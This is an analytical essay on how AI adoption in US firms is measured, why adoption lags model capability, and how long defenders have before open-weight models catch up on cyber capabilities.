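In late 2025 a Census Bureau survey found that about 18 percent of American firms used AI, while a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that 78 percent of the workforce had an employer that used it. Both figures can be accurate, because the first is a share of firms and the second a share of workers. Most firms have yet to adopt AI, but most workers are already at a firm that has, at least in the limited sense that someone there uses it.

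### Why the estimates run from 18 to 78 percent

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys. The Census Bureau sends its questionnaire to 200,000 firms every two weeks, gets about 20,000 replies and publishes the share of firms that use AI, counting each firm equally. Since 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, the result mostly describes small businesses. The Atlanta Fed surveyed 1,032 executives, gave larger employers more weight and found 78 percent adoption. That figure includes everyone who works at a large company that uses AI anywhere, even if most of them never use it. The Real-Time Population Survey, run by academic and Federal Reserve economists, asks workers directly. In November 2025, 41 percent said they used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, for their job.

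Allen thought that most of the variation probably came from whom each survey samples and whether it counts firms or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper published a month later and based on an extended version of the survey, reports that the 18 percent rises to 32 percent when larger employers get more weight. This suggests that firm size explains only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys.

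Much of the rest probably comes from how the survey questions are worded. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, and counted a firm as using AI if it used any of them. Only 54 percent of the workforce had an employer that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Census Bureau asks one general question about the past two weeks, and respondents may easily forget that their accounting software includes AI. Executives may also overstate their firms' use because, as Allen noted, they could now feel pressure to report it.

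The Census survey seems to miss some use. A survey of firms, weighted by employment, should give a higher figure than a survey of workers, because a single user makes the whole firm count as an adopter. Yet the Census figure is 32 percent, below the 41 percent of workers who reported using generative AI. This is partly because some employees use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. When the Census Bureau asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, the employment-weighted figure was 41 percent.

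An even larger undercount ended in November 2025, when the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the new wording almost doubled the measured rate, from about 10 to 17 percent, with no surge in actual use. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) reports that the Bureau had interviewed firms that answered no to the old question while using AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, had campaigned for the change and publishes a rival index. It also spoke to a Census economist who opposed the new wording because it made the 2023 to 2025 data useless for tracking growth.

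The economists at the St. Louis Fed, three of whom run the Real-Time Population Survey, think answers to the new question still greatly understate AI use. In European countries, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. If American firms followed that pattern, the production figure of about 7 percent in early 2025 would imply that 34 percent used AI for any purpose, twice the share measured with the new question. The European survey may get more positive answers because it lists eight technologies. The extrapolation is also fragile, since applying it to the October 2025 production figure of 10 percent gives 45 percent.

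### The series since 2024

Each series in the table defines adoption differently, so the table is much more useful for tracking one series over time than for comparing levels between series. The September figures for the old Census question and the 2024 figure for the Real-Time Population Survey are calculated from the growth that Allen reports.

| Series | What counts as adoption | Early reading | Late 2025 | Latest reading |
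|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, old question | Firm used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | 5.7% (September 2024) | 9.6% (September 2025) | Ended |
| Census, new question | Firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | None | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Worker uses generative AI for their job | 31.0% (November 2024) | 40.7% (November 2025) | 40.7% (November 2025) |
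| Gallup | Employee uses AI in their role at least a few times a year | 40% (second quarter of 2025) | 46% (fourth quarter of 2025) | 52% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Ramp | Business paid for an AI product that month | Just over 25% (start of 2025) | 45.0% (November 2025) | 56.8% (October 2026) |

The recent Census readings come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation by a consultant who sells AI services to hospitals. They stop in early October because the Bureau then changed its question again. Under a presidential order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and reminds respondents that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two readings under the new name were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change does not seem to have confused respondents.

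Gallup surveys more than 20,000 employees each quarter. It counts anyone who uses AI a few times a year as a user, which partly explains why its figures are higher than those of the Real-Time Population Survey. Ramp has the advantage of observing payments, which come from more than 85,000 businesses according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). But it counts a firm with one subscription as an adopter and leaves out a firm whose staff all use free chatbots. Ramp's customers are also probably keener on new software than the average firm. Ramp changed its method in June 2026, when it published *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, so its earlier and later figures are not strictly comparable.

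Surveys of small businesses vary just as widely. Averaging six successive Census surveys, Willison found that 23 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI by October 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that 66 percent of small businesses did, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Among 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small-business owners, 86 percent used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who sign up for a course on growing their business are presumably quicker to try new tools, and Goldman Sachs did not claim that they represent small firms in general.

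### How deeply adopters use it

A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts as an adopter, and so does a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents. Most adopters' use of AI is closer to the first example. In the extended Census survey, run from November 2025 to January 2026, 57 percent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the questionnaire. Sales and marketing was the most common function. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI did so solely to help workers with their tasks.

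Executives make little use of AI themselves. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The research team comes mainly from central banks and universities, with public and charitable funding. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない?* (2026), a Japanese account of the survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, but executives spent an average of only 1.5 hours a week with it, and 28 percent never used it. The American data come from the same Atlanta Fed survey that produced the 78 percent figure, so the two results are not independent.

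About nine in ten executives reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. This is the strongest sign that adoption so far has been shallow, but executives cannot see how their firms would have done without AI, and they could easily miss a gain of half a percent. Many firms had also used AI for only part of that period.

The executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Since 60 percent of them expected no effect on productivity, the other 40 percent must have expected an average gain of about 3.5 percent. American employees who answered the same questions expected a productivity gain of 0.9 percent and a slight increase in employment.

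In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten organisations used AI, but fewer than half had moved past the pilot stage. McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries about their organisations. The sample leans towards large companies, as 36 percent of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Benaich, an investor, points out that respondents' answers cannot establish that a whole company has deployed AI.

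AI spending is very uneven across firms. In October 2026 the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee, less than the monthly price of one ChatGPT Plus subscription, while the top 1 percent of firms spent a median of $10,200. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Most of those businesses are in technology, finance and technical services, and many are backed by venture capital. Software engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

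OpenAI's sevenfold gap in reasoning use between heavy and typical ChatGPT users suggests that individuals differ too. Heavy users drew almost three times as much reasoning per message. Roughly speaking, they sent just over twice as many messages and asked for harder work in each. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber, so even heavy users may have room to use more. But the company's staff are not a neutral standard for how much use is worthwhile. The comparison between subscribers also excludes people who use ChatGPT free or through a company account.

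Survey estimates of workers' AI use are closest for daily use, perhaps because people remember it more easily than occasional use. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 12 percent of workers used AI daily in November 2025. *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports the same figure from Gallup for that autumn. The surveys differ on whether users are becoming more dependent on AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, daily users made up 29 percent of all users in both November 2024 and November 2025, so growth came from more people using AI rather than from a larger share of users using it daily. In Gallup's data, that share rose from 20 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 29 percent a year later, when 15 percent of employees used AI daily, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

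### Adoption beside capability

Between November 2024 and November 2025, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 136.6 to 153.1. If task length doubles roughly every five points, the best models could handle tasks about ten times as long by the end of that year. Over the same period, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose by less than a third, from 31 to 41 percent.

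The ratio between the changes in capability and adoption does not measure how much the adoption gap has grown. An adoption share that starts at 31 percent cannot rise tenfold, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. The capability index has an arbitrary zero, so percentage changes in its score are meaningless, and converting the score into task length gives a different ratio. The choice of adoption series also matters, because Ramp's figure nearly doubled in about 15 months while the worker survey's figure grew much more slowly.

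Counts of users also don't measure what happens after someone starts using AI. A person who has used the same chatbot since 2024 has received better models without doing anything, so some new capability reaches users even when their number is constant. But many may still ask it only to tidy up emails, in which case the better models have hardly changed their work.

The series can still provide a rough estimate of how fast basic use is spreading, assuming that every worker and firm will eventually use AI. The next table shows the net share of remaining non-users who became users over a year. It also converts that share into k, the proportional rate in the simple model of the overhang, which the worked example assumed to be 0.5. The calculations are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the pace would hold during a plateau.

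| Series | Period | Non-users who became users, per year | Implied k | Non-users who would start in a two-year plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, new question | November 2025 to October 2026 | 10% | 0.10 | 19% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2024 to November 2025 | 14% | 0.15 | 26% |
| Gallup | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 20% | 0.22 | 36% |
| Ramp | November 2025 to October 2026 | 23% | 0.26 | 41% |

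All four rates are well below 0.5, at about 0.25 or less. They depend heavily on the assumption that everyone will eventually adopt AI. If only 60 percent of workers ever have a use for generative AI, the worker survey implies a k of about 0.4, because fewer people are left to adopt it. The rates also describe only first use, which is the easy part of adoption. Nobody has a comparable series for the share of the work AI could do that it actually does.

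### The apparent flattening of late 2025

In the second half of 2025, several measures suggested that firms had stopped adopting AI. Among companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI in production fell from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent by the end of August, according to Census data that Willison charted. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated in November that the employment-weighted rate for all firms had fallen by one percentage point to 11 percent, and concluded that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy". Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported that its adoption index had held at 45 percent in November.

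Models improved during this period while the number of firms using AI stalled or fell, which suggests that capability alone does not determine adoption. GPT-5 set a new capability record in August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat it by three points in November, the month when Ramp's index was flat. The index had also levelled off in the spring of 2025 (Mousicos, 2025, *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off*), shortly after OpenAI's o3 raised the record by several points.

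But slower progress in AI capability may also have contributed to the stall. The capability record barely moved between August and the middle of November, which overlapped with part of the stall. Ramp's explanation for the flat month was roughly that a big improvement in the models had set off the rapid growth in adoption earlier in 2025, and its effect had worn off. Growth resumed in December, after Gemini 3 Pro appeared and as OpenAI released GPT-5.2. This would suggest that capability does affect adoption, with a delay, but a few months of data can't settle it.

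Some of the flattening may not have been real. Large companies make up about 2 percent of the replies to the Census survey, or roughly 440 in each round. Before weighting, a two-point fall therefore means about nine fewer firms answering yes. The old question also missed most office uses, and a firm could easily have cut back an AI experiment in production while its finance department bought chatbots. Ramp gave a figure of 56 percent for July 2026 in a report that TechInformed covered, but the monthly gains it published later imply about 55 percent, a difference large enough to account for one flat month.

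Workers' use of AI, meanwhile, kept growing. The Real-Time Population Survey recorded its strongest growth in use at work between August and November 2025, almost exactly the months when frontier capability did not advance. In Gallup's surveys, the share of employees who used AI at all rose by only one percentage point between August and autumn, but the share using it at least a few times a week rose from 23 to 26 percent. This is the closest the adoption data come to showing that use can keep growing when capability doesn't. But the period lasted only three months, and many people may still have been discovering what GPT-5 could do.

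Adoption picked up again in 2026. The Census figure rose by about 0.4 points a month until early May, then by about a point a month until October. At first the growth was confined to firms with at least 20 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Among companies with 250 or more employees, use rose from about 30 percent in February to 41 percent in October, so the previous summer's fall was temporary. In Gallup's survey, the share of employees whose organisation had introduced AI tools rose from 41 to 47 percent in a single quarter, though one in five employees still didn't know whether theirs had.

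Firms largely foresaw the early part of this growth. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 percent were, according to TechInformed's report on a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis study. Firms made those plans before they could try the models released in spring 2026. So at any given time, firms have probably already planned at least a few months of further adoption, which would continue into the start of a plateau. Their forecasts have been less accurate in the past. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent.

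Ramp's index crossed 50 percent in March 2026 and then slowed, gaining 0.4 points in August and 0.6 in September. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Ramp suggested that adoption was near the top of its S-curve, meaning that most firms that would ever adopt AI had already done so. This may be true of Ramp's customers, but it seems premature for American firms in general. Their adoption was speeding up, and in October three-quarters of them still told the Census Bureau that they did not use AI or did not know whether they did.

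If Ramp is right about its own customers, further growth among them has to come from heavier use. The median firm's spending rose by less than a dollar per employee in October, but the average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21 percent in a month, so spending understates how much use is growing. Customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian thinks this work suits cheap, fast models better than the most capable ones, which would make it the kind of adoption least dependent on progress at the frontier.

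## Why adoption lags, and whether a stable model would speed it up

Most firms that use AI don't yet depend on it for important work. Suppose a frontier model can find and fix a bug that occasionally makes a bank's payment software charge a customer twice. The bank still has a lot to do before it can leave such repairs to the model.

### From a capable model to a firm that relies on it

The bank needs to know how often the model gets such repairs right and how long it takes to check them. Suppose a programmer needs h hours for the repair, the model succeeds with probability p, and checking its attempt takes c hours. If the attempt fails, the programmer does the repair by hand. Using the model then takes c + (1 − p)h hours on average, which is less than h only if c is less than ph. So a model that succeeds half the time saves time on a five-hour repair if checking takes one hour, but wastes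 time if checking takes three. This assumes that the checker catches every failure. In payment software, one missed error could easily cost the bank more than all the saved hours are worth.

The model also needs the code, the error logs and perhaps customer records, which may be in separate systems with different access rules. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, reports that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, returned from the World Economic Forum in January with the view that deployment depends on return on investment, clean data and simpler systems. She called deployment a problem of managing change rather than of belief in AI. OpenAI has an interest in that diagnosis because it places the obstacle in the customer's organisation rather than in the product, but old and scattered data is a real obstacle for a bank.

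Adopters also have to change how they work. If a bank updates its payment software once a month, it gains little from a model that cuts the time for a repair from a day to an hour. To benefit, it would need automated tests, more frequent updates and rules about which repairs a model may start without approval.

Someone also has to check the model's work, and there are signs that organisations are doing less of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests (proposed code changes) at 224 organisations with AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace, although this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Among "fleet operators",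 the group that reviewed least, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. The bank could adopt AI faster by skipping this check, but it would then rely on software that none of its staff had read.

If a repair goes wrong, the bank has to answer to its customers and regulators, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. That gives it a reason to keep people who can take responsibility. Something similar may be happening in radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has 55 percent more radiologists than it did then, according to the British magazine Prospect. Liability is only one possible reason. Demand for scans may also have grown, and radiologists do more than read images.

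Finally, the bank's programmers have to learn which repairs to delegate, how to describe them and what the model's mistakes look like.

### Factory electrification and the J-curve

The economic historian Paul David described a much longer delay of this kind in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until the early 1920s.

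In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners put an electric motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up cheaper single-storey factories, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. David thought owners held back mainly because their old factories still worked and weren't worth scrapping. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and he found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the difference.

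Power became much cheaper during those forty years, so electricity was not a stable technology. But the idea of giving each machine its own motor was decades old by the 1920s, so waiting for better motors explains little of the delay. If AI adoption depends as much on rebuilding, it would continue through a plateau of a year or two but not get very far.

Firms can look unproductive while they reorganise around a new technology, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns ten of them to reorganise its records for AI. Sales fall by a tenth and the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops. The reorganised records are valuable, but national accounts mostly leave out assets of this kind. When the records later raise sales, the statistics count the whole gain as higher productivity,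 because they left out the investment that produced it. Measured productivity dips below its true level and then climbs steeply, roughly in the shape of a J. The paper estimated that, with the omitted assets related to computer hardware and software included, American productivity was 15.9 percent higher by the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

About nine in ten executives have seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity. Their firms could be at the bottom of a J-curve, or AI could be doing little for them, and productivity data alone can't show which. A plateau would help distinguish the two, because if firms have been making the investments behind a J-curve, some should pay off even while the models stay the same.

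### The argument that diffusion has its own speed limits

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalised from cases like electrification. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the four stages in their argument: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms choose to use the products, and organisations, laws and norms change to suit them. In a talk based on the essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argued that every stage has speed limits, including reliability, learning, safety, organisational change and law. He expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Slow deployment can also slow invention, because developers learn from real use what to improve.

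If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms already have more AI capability than they can absorb, so they would lose little from a plateau. Their own pace of change would still limit adoption.

The strongest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will eventually be so capable that any estimate of what it can't do would be moot. This reply has little force during a plateau because it depends on continued progress, but it becomes important again when progress resumes.

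A weaker version applies even to existing models, because AI can do some of the work of adoption. A coding agent can write many of the tests that a bank needs before it trusts coding agents, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The agent can't grant itself regulatory approval or take legal responsibility, so this would loosen only some of the limits on adoption. Still, it is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did.

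Expert surveys are poor evidence that adoption will lag behind capability by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The 69-year difference is probably due more to the wording of the questions than to slow diffusion.

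### Whether the gap is real

In all these explanations, the models are good enough and something else is holding firms back. The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts this, at least for consumers. In a passage that Willison quotes, he wrote that OpenAI's talk of a gap seemed like a way to avoid admitting "that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that many people clearly want. He argued that a chatbot hasn't changed people's lives if they open it twice a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day.

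Evans's criticism is much weaker for programming, which accounts for most of the AI spending that firms can trace to a department. He also pointed out that 90 percent or more of ChatGPT's users don't pay, and that advertising could fund their access to the most powerful models. Their present habits are therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a frontier model.

Reliability is the more serious doubt for firms. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours for a 50 percent success rate, but only 27 minutes for an 80 percent success rate. A firm that needs the model to succeed four times out of five can therefore give it tasks only about a tenth as long as the better-known 50 percent horizon. If both horizons double every four months, the 80 percent horizon will take about 14 months to reach today's 50 percent horizon.

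This part of the gap closes by itself when models improve, and a plateau would stop that. Firms could still get more reliable results from the same model. If the bank had tests that could identify a correct repair, it could let the model try three times. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed in 87.5 percent of cases. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model will often repeat the same mistake.

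Tools that look useful can turn out to save no time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks, and they took 19 percent longer on those than on the rest. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20 percent. Programmers like these would have lost nothing by ignoring AI in early 2025, however well it scored on benchmarks. The trial was small, though, and these programmers had little to gain from AI because they knew their code intimately and their projects had very high standards.

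A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time taken by 18 percent for the returning programmers and 4 percent for the new ones, although both estimates are compatible with no effect. The true benefit is probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR considers the results unreliable, but thinks it likely that AI helped programmers more by early 2026 than it had a year before.

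People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question. But respondents also said that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown. The two studies covered different people, and value is not the same as speed, but this is still a reason to discount the survey. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

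So some of the apparent gap in early 2025 wasn't real, at least for expert programmers working on mature software. By 2026 more of it was probably real, because the models had improved.

### Where the extra code goes

Even when AI speeds up a task, later steps can hold back the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 percent, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50 percent and the number of releases to users by 30 percent. More new apps also appeared in the big app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

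Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code and the human effort that follows each account for half the cost of a stage of production. At that elasticity, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the stage's output by only 26 percent if the human effort stayed the same.

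Firms would therefore lose few releases if code-writing ability alone plateaued, because they are no longer short of code. They could use the time to hire reviewers or improve their tests, but they would miss out on future models good enough to take over more of the reviewing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bottleneck at one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. Among the 802 developers studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI. The gain averaged about 50 percent after three months of use and reached 100 percent after nine.

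The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure would miss problems that take longer to appear.

Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was 12 percent and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Old code may be holding this company back, much as old buildings held back factory owners. The company had no limits on AI spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

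### What a stable model would change

A stable model would probably not speed up adoption overall, though it might in organisations that take a long time to test and approve anything new.

If AI capability plateaued, organisations that are holding off for a better model could stop waiting. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that a firm may sensibly postpone buying a technology if it expects a much better version soon. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A hospital that began six months of testing when Sonnet 4.5 came out would have approved a model that was already two releases behind. In a plateau, its tests would still apply to the best model on the market when they ended. A hospital can already keep its test results relevant for longer by staying with an older model until the developer withdraws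 it, but its competitors may then be using a better one. The studies of programmers can't show how common this waiting is, because they mostly follow people who have already started using AI.

With a stable model, staff training and procedures would also stay valid for longer. Output grew steadily at the company He and colleagues studied, which fits the idea that people get better with practice. But models improved over the same months, and the data could not separate the two effects. When the researchers estimated the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, it seemed as large as the effects of the real ones.

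Demirer and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of practice from that of better models. GitHub launched its autocomplete tool in June 2022, and as far as they know the underlying model did not change until February 2023. People who adopted the tool in its first three weeks got an early boost, and after that their gains stopped growing. Across all autocomplete users in the study, the increase in commits was 61 percent in the first ten weeks, partly because people were trying out the tool, and 36 percent in weeks 21 to 30. Early Claude Code users' gains also fell and then levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Demirer and colleagues concluded that better models mattered more than learning. They also cite a study of the Cursor code editor in which people sent its agents 44 percent more messages per week after the late-2025 releases of Opus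 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with the increase concentrated in more complex tasks.

This is the best evidence that a plateau would slow growth in the benefits people get from AI, but it mostly concerns individuals working on public projects. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code as a person types, so users have little to learn and firms have no reason to reorganise. Thirty weeks is also too short to see the kind of rebuilding David described.

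New models seem to have less effect on whether people start using a tool at all. The number of developers adopting Claude Code each week climbed steeply around the release of Opus 4 in May 2025, but Anthropic also made Claude Code generally available that day. Adoption of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, jumped in early June when OpenAI gave it internet access and made it available on cheaper subscriptions. New users then kept arriving at a roughly steady rate, with no comparable jump when OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. Companies could still improve their products and lower their prices during a plateau.

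In the simple model of the overhang, the adjustment rate k has to rise from 0.5 to about 0.7 during a one-year plateau to offset a full catch-up jump. The evidence from programmers suggests, if anything, that k would fall. A rise is more plausible in hospitals and banks, where testing and approving a model can take longer than it stays at the frontier, but these institutions also tend to need the most reliable models. If existing models make too many mistakes for them, they would have no better model to approve during a plateau.

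## How long defenders keep their head start

Attackers may get a dangerous AI capability only months after it first appears. A hospital that is slow to protect itself could then lose its patient records, which is worse than the efficiency it loses by adopting AI slowly.

### Why restrictions only buy time

The best models cost more to train each year, but any given level of capability gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, concludes that governments can track the frontier by watching the few developers with enormous computing clusters, but can't contain a fixed capability for long. To stop terrorists from using AI to hack a power grid, they would have to restrict that level of skill permanently. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later, so the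 restriction would require increasing surveillance and still become less effective over time.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) describe the same process as two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect lets more people afford a given capability, and the performance effect gives a developer with a constant budget a better model each year. The biggest spenders therefore reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead even as earlier ones spread.

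The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of roughly three quarters each year. If frontier capabilities became cheaper at that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would match a given frontier model after about 21 months, and one with a hundredth after three and a half years.

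In practice most people don't have to wait that long. Pilz and colleagues assumed for simplicity that people can use only the models they train themselves, but once a developer releases a model's weights, others can use it without training their own. The length of the adaptation buffer therefore depends mainly on how far the best open-weight developer is behind the frontier.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability for a limited time, and she welcomes the practice of keeping frontier models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities better, so that defensive work can begin before they arrive. OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that capability had already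 begun.

She doesn't claim these buffers will be long enough. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. New techniques could also make models that are already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people. It does not cover loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

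### Measuring the buffer

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lag in 2026 was about four months, judging by Kimi K3 in July. The same model was 95 days behind on Raschka's index.

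General scores are only a rough guide to hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short cyber tasks and on simulated networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models in mid-2026 trailed the closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both ends of the newer range come from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It matched closed models four months old on the short tasks, but only a model almost seven months old on the simulated networks. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests.

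A model's lag can also differ by field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart, found that the model matched one from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. For some skills, no lag can be calculated yet. In joint tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack, which only a handful of closed models had done, in one of ten attempts. But given 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never produced an exploit (a working attack on a flaw) that could run any code the attacker chose. The leading closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

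Estimates for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, are further apart. The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. One likely reason is that the frontier jumped in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. An open model's lag is counted from April if it scores just above those models, but from whatever led in February if it scores just below them, so a small difference in score can add two months.

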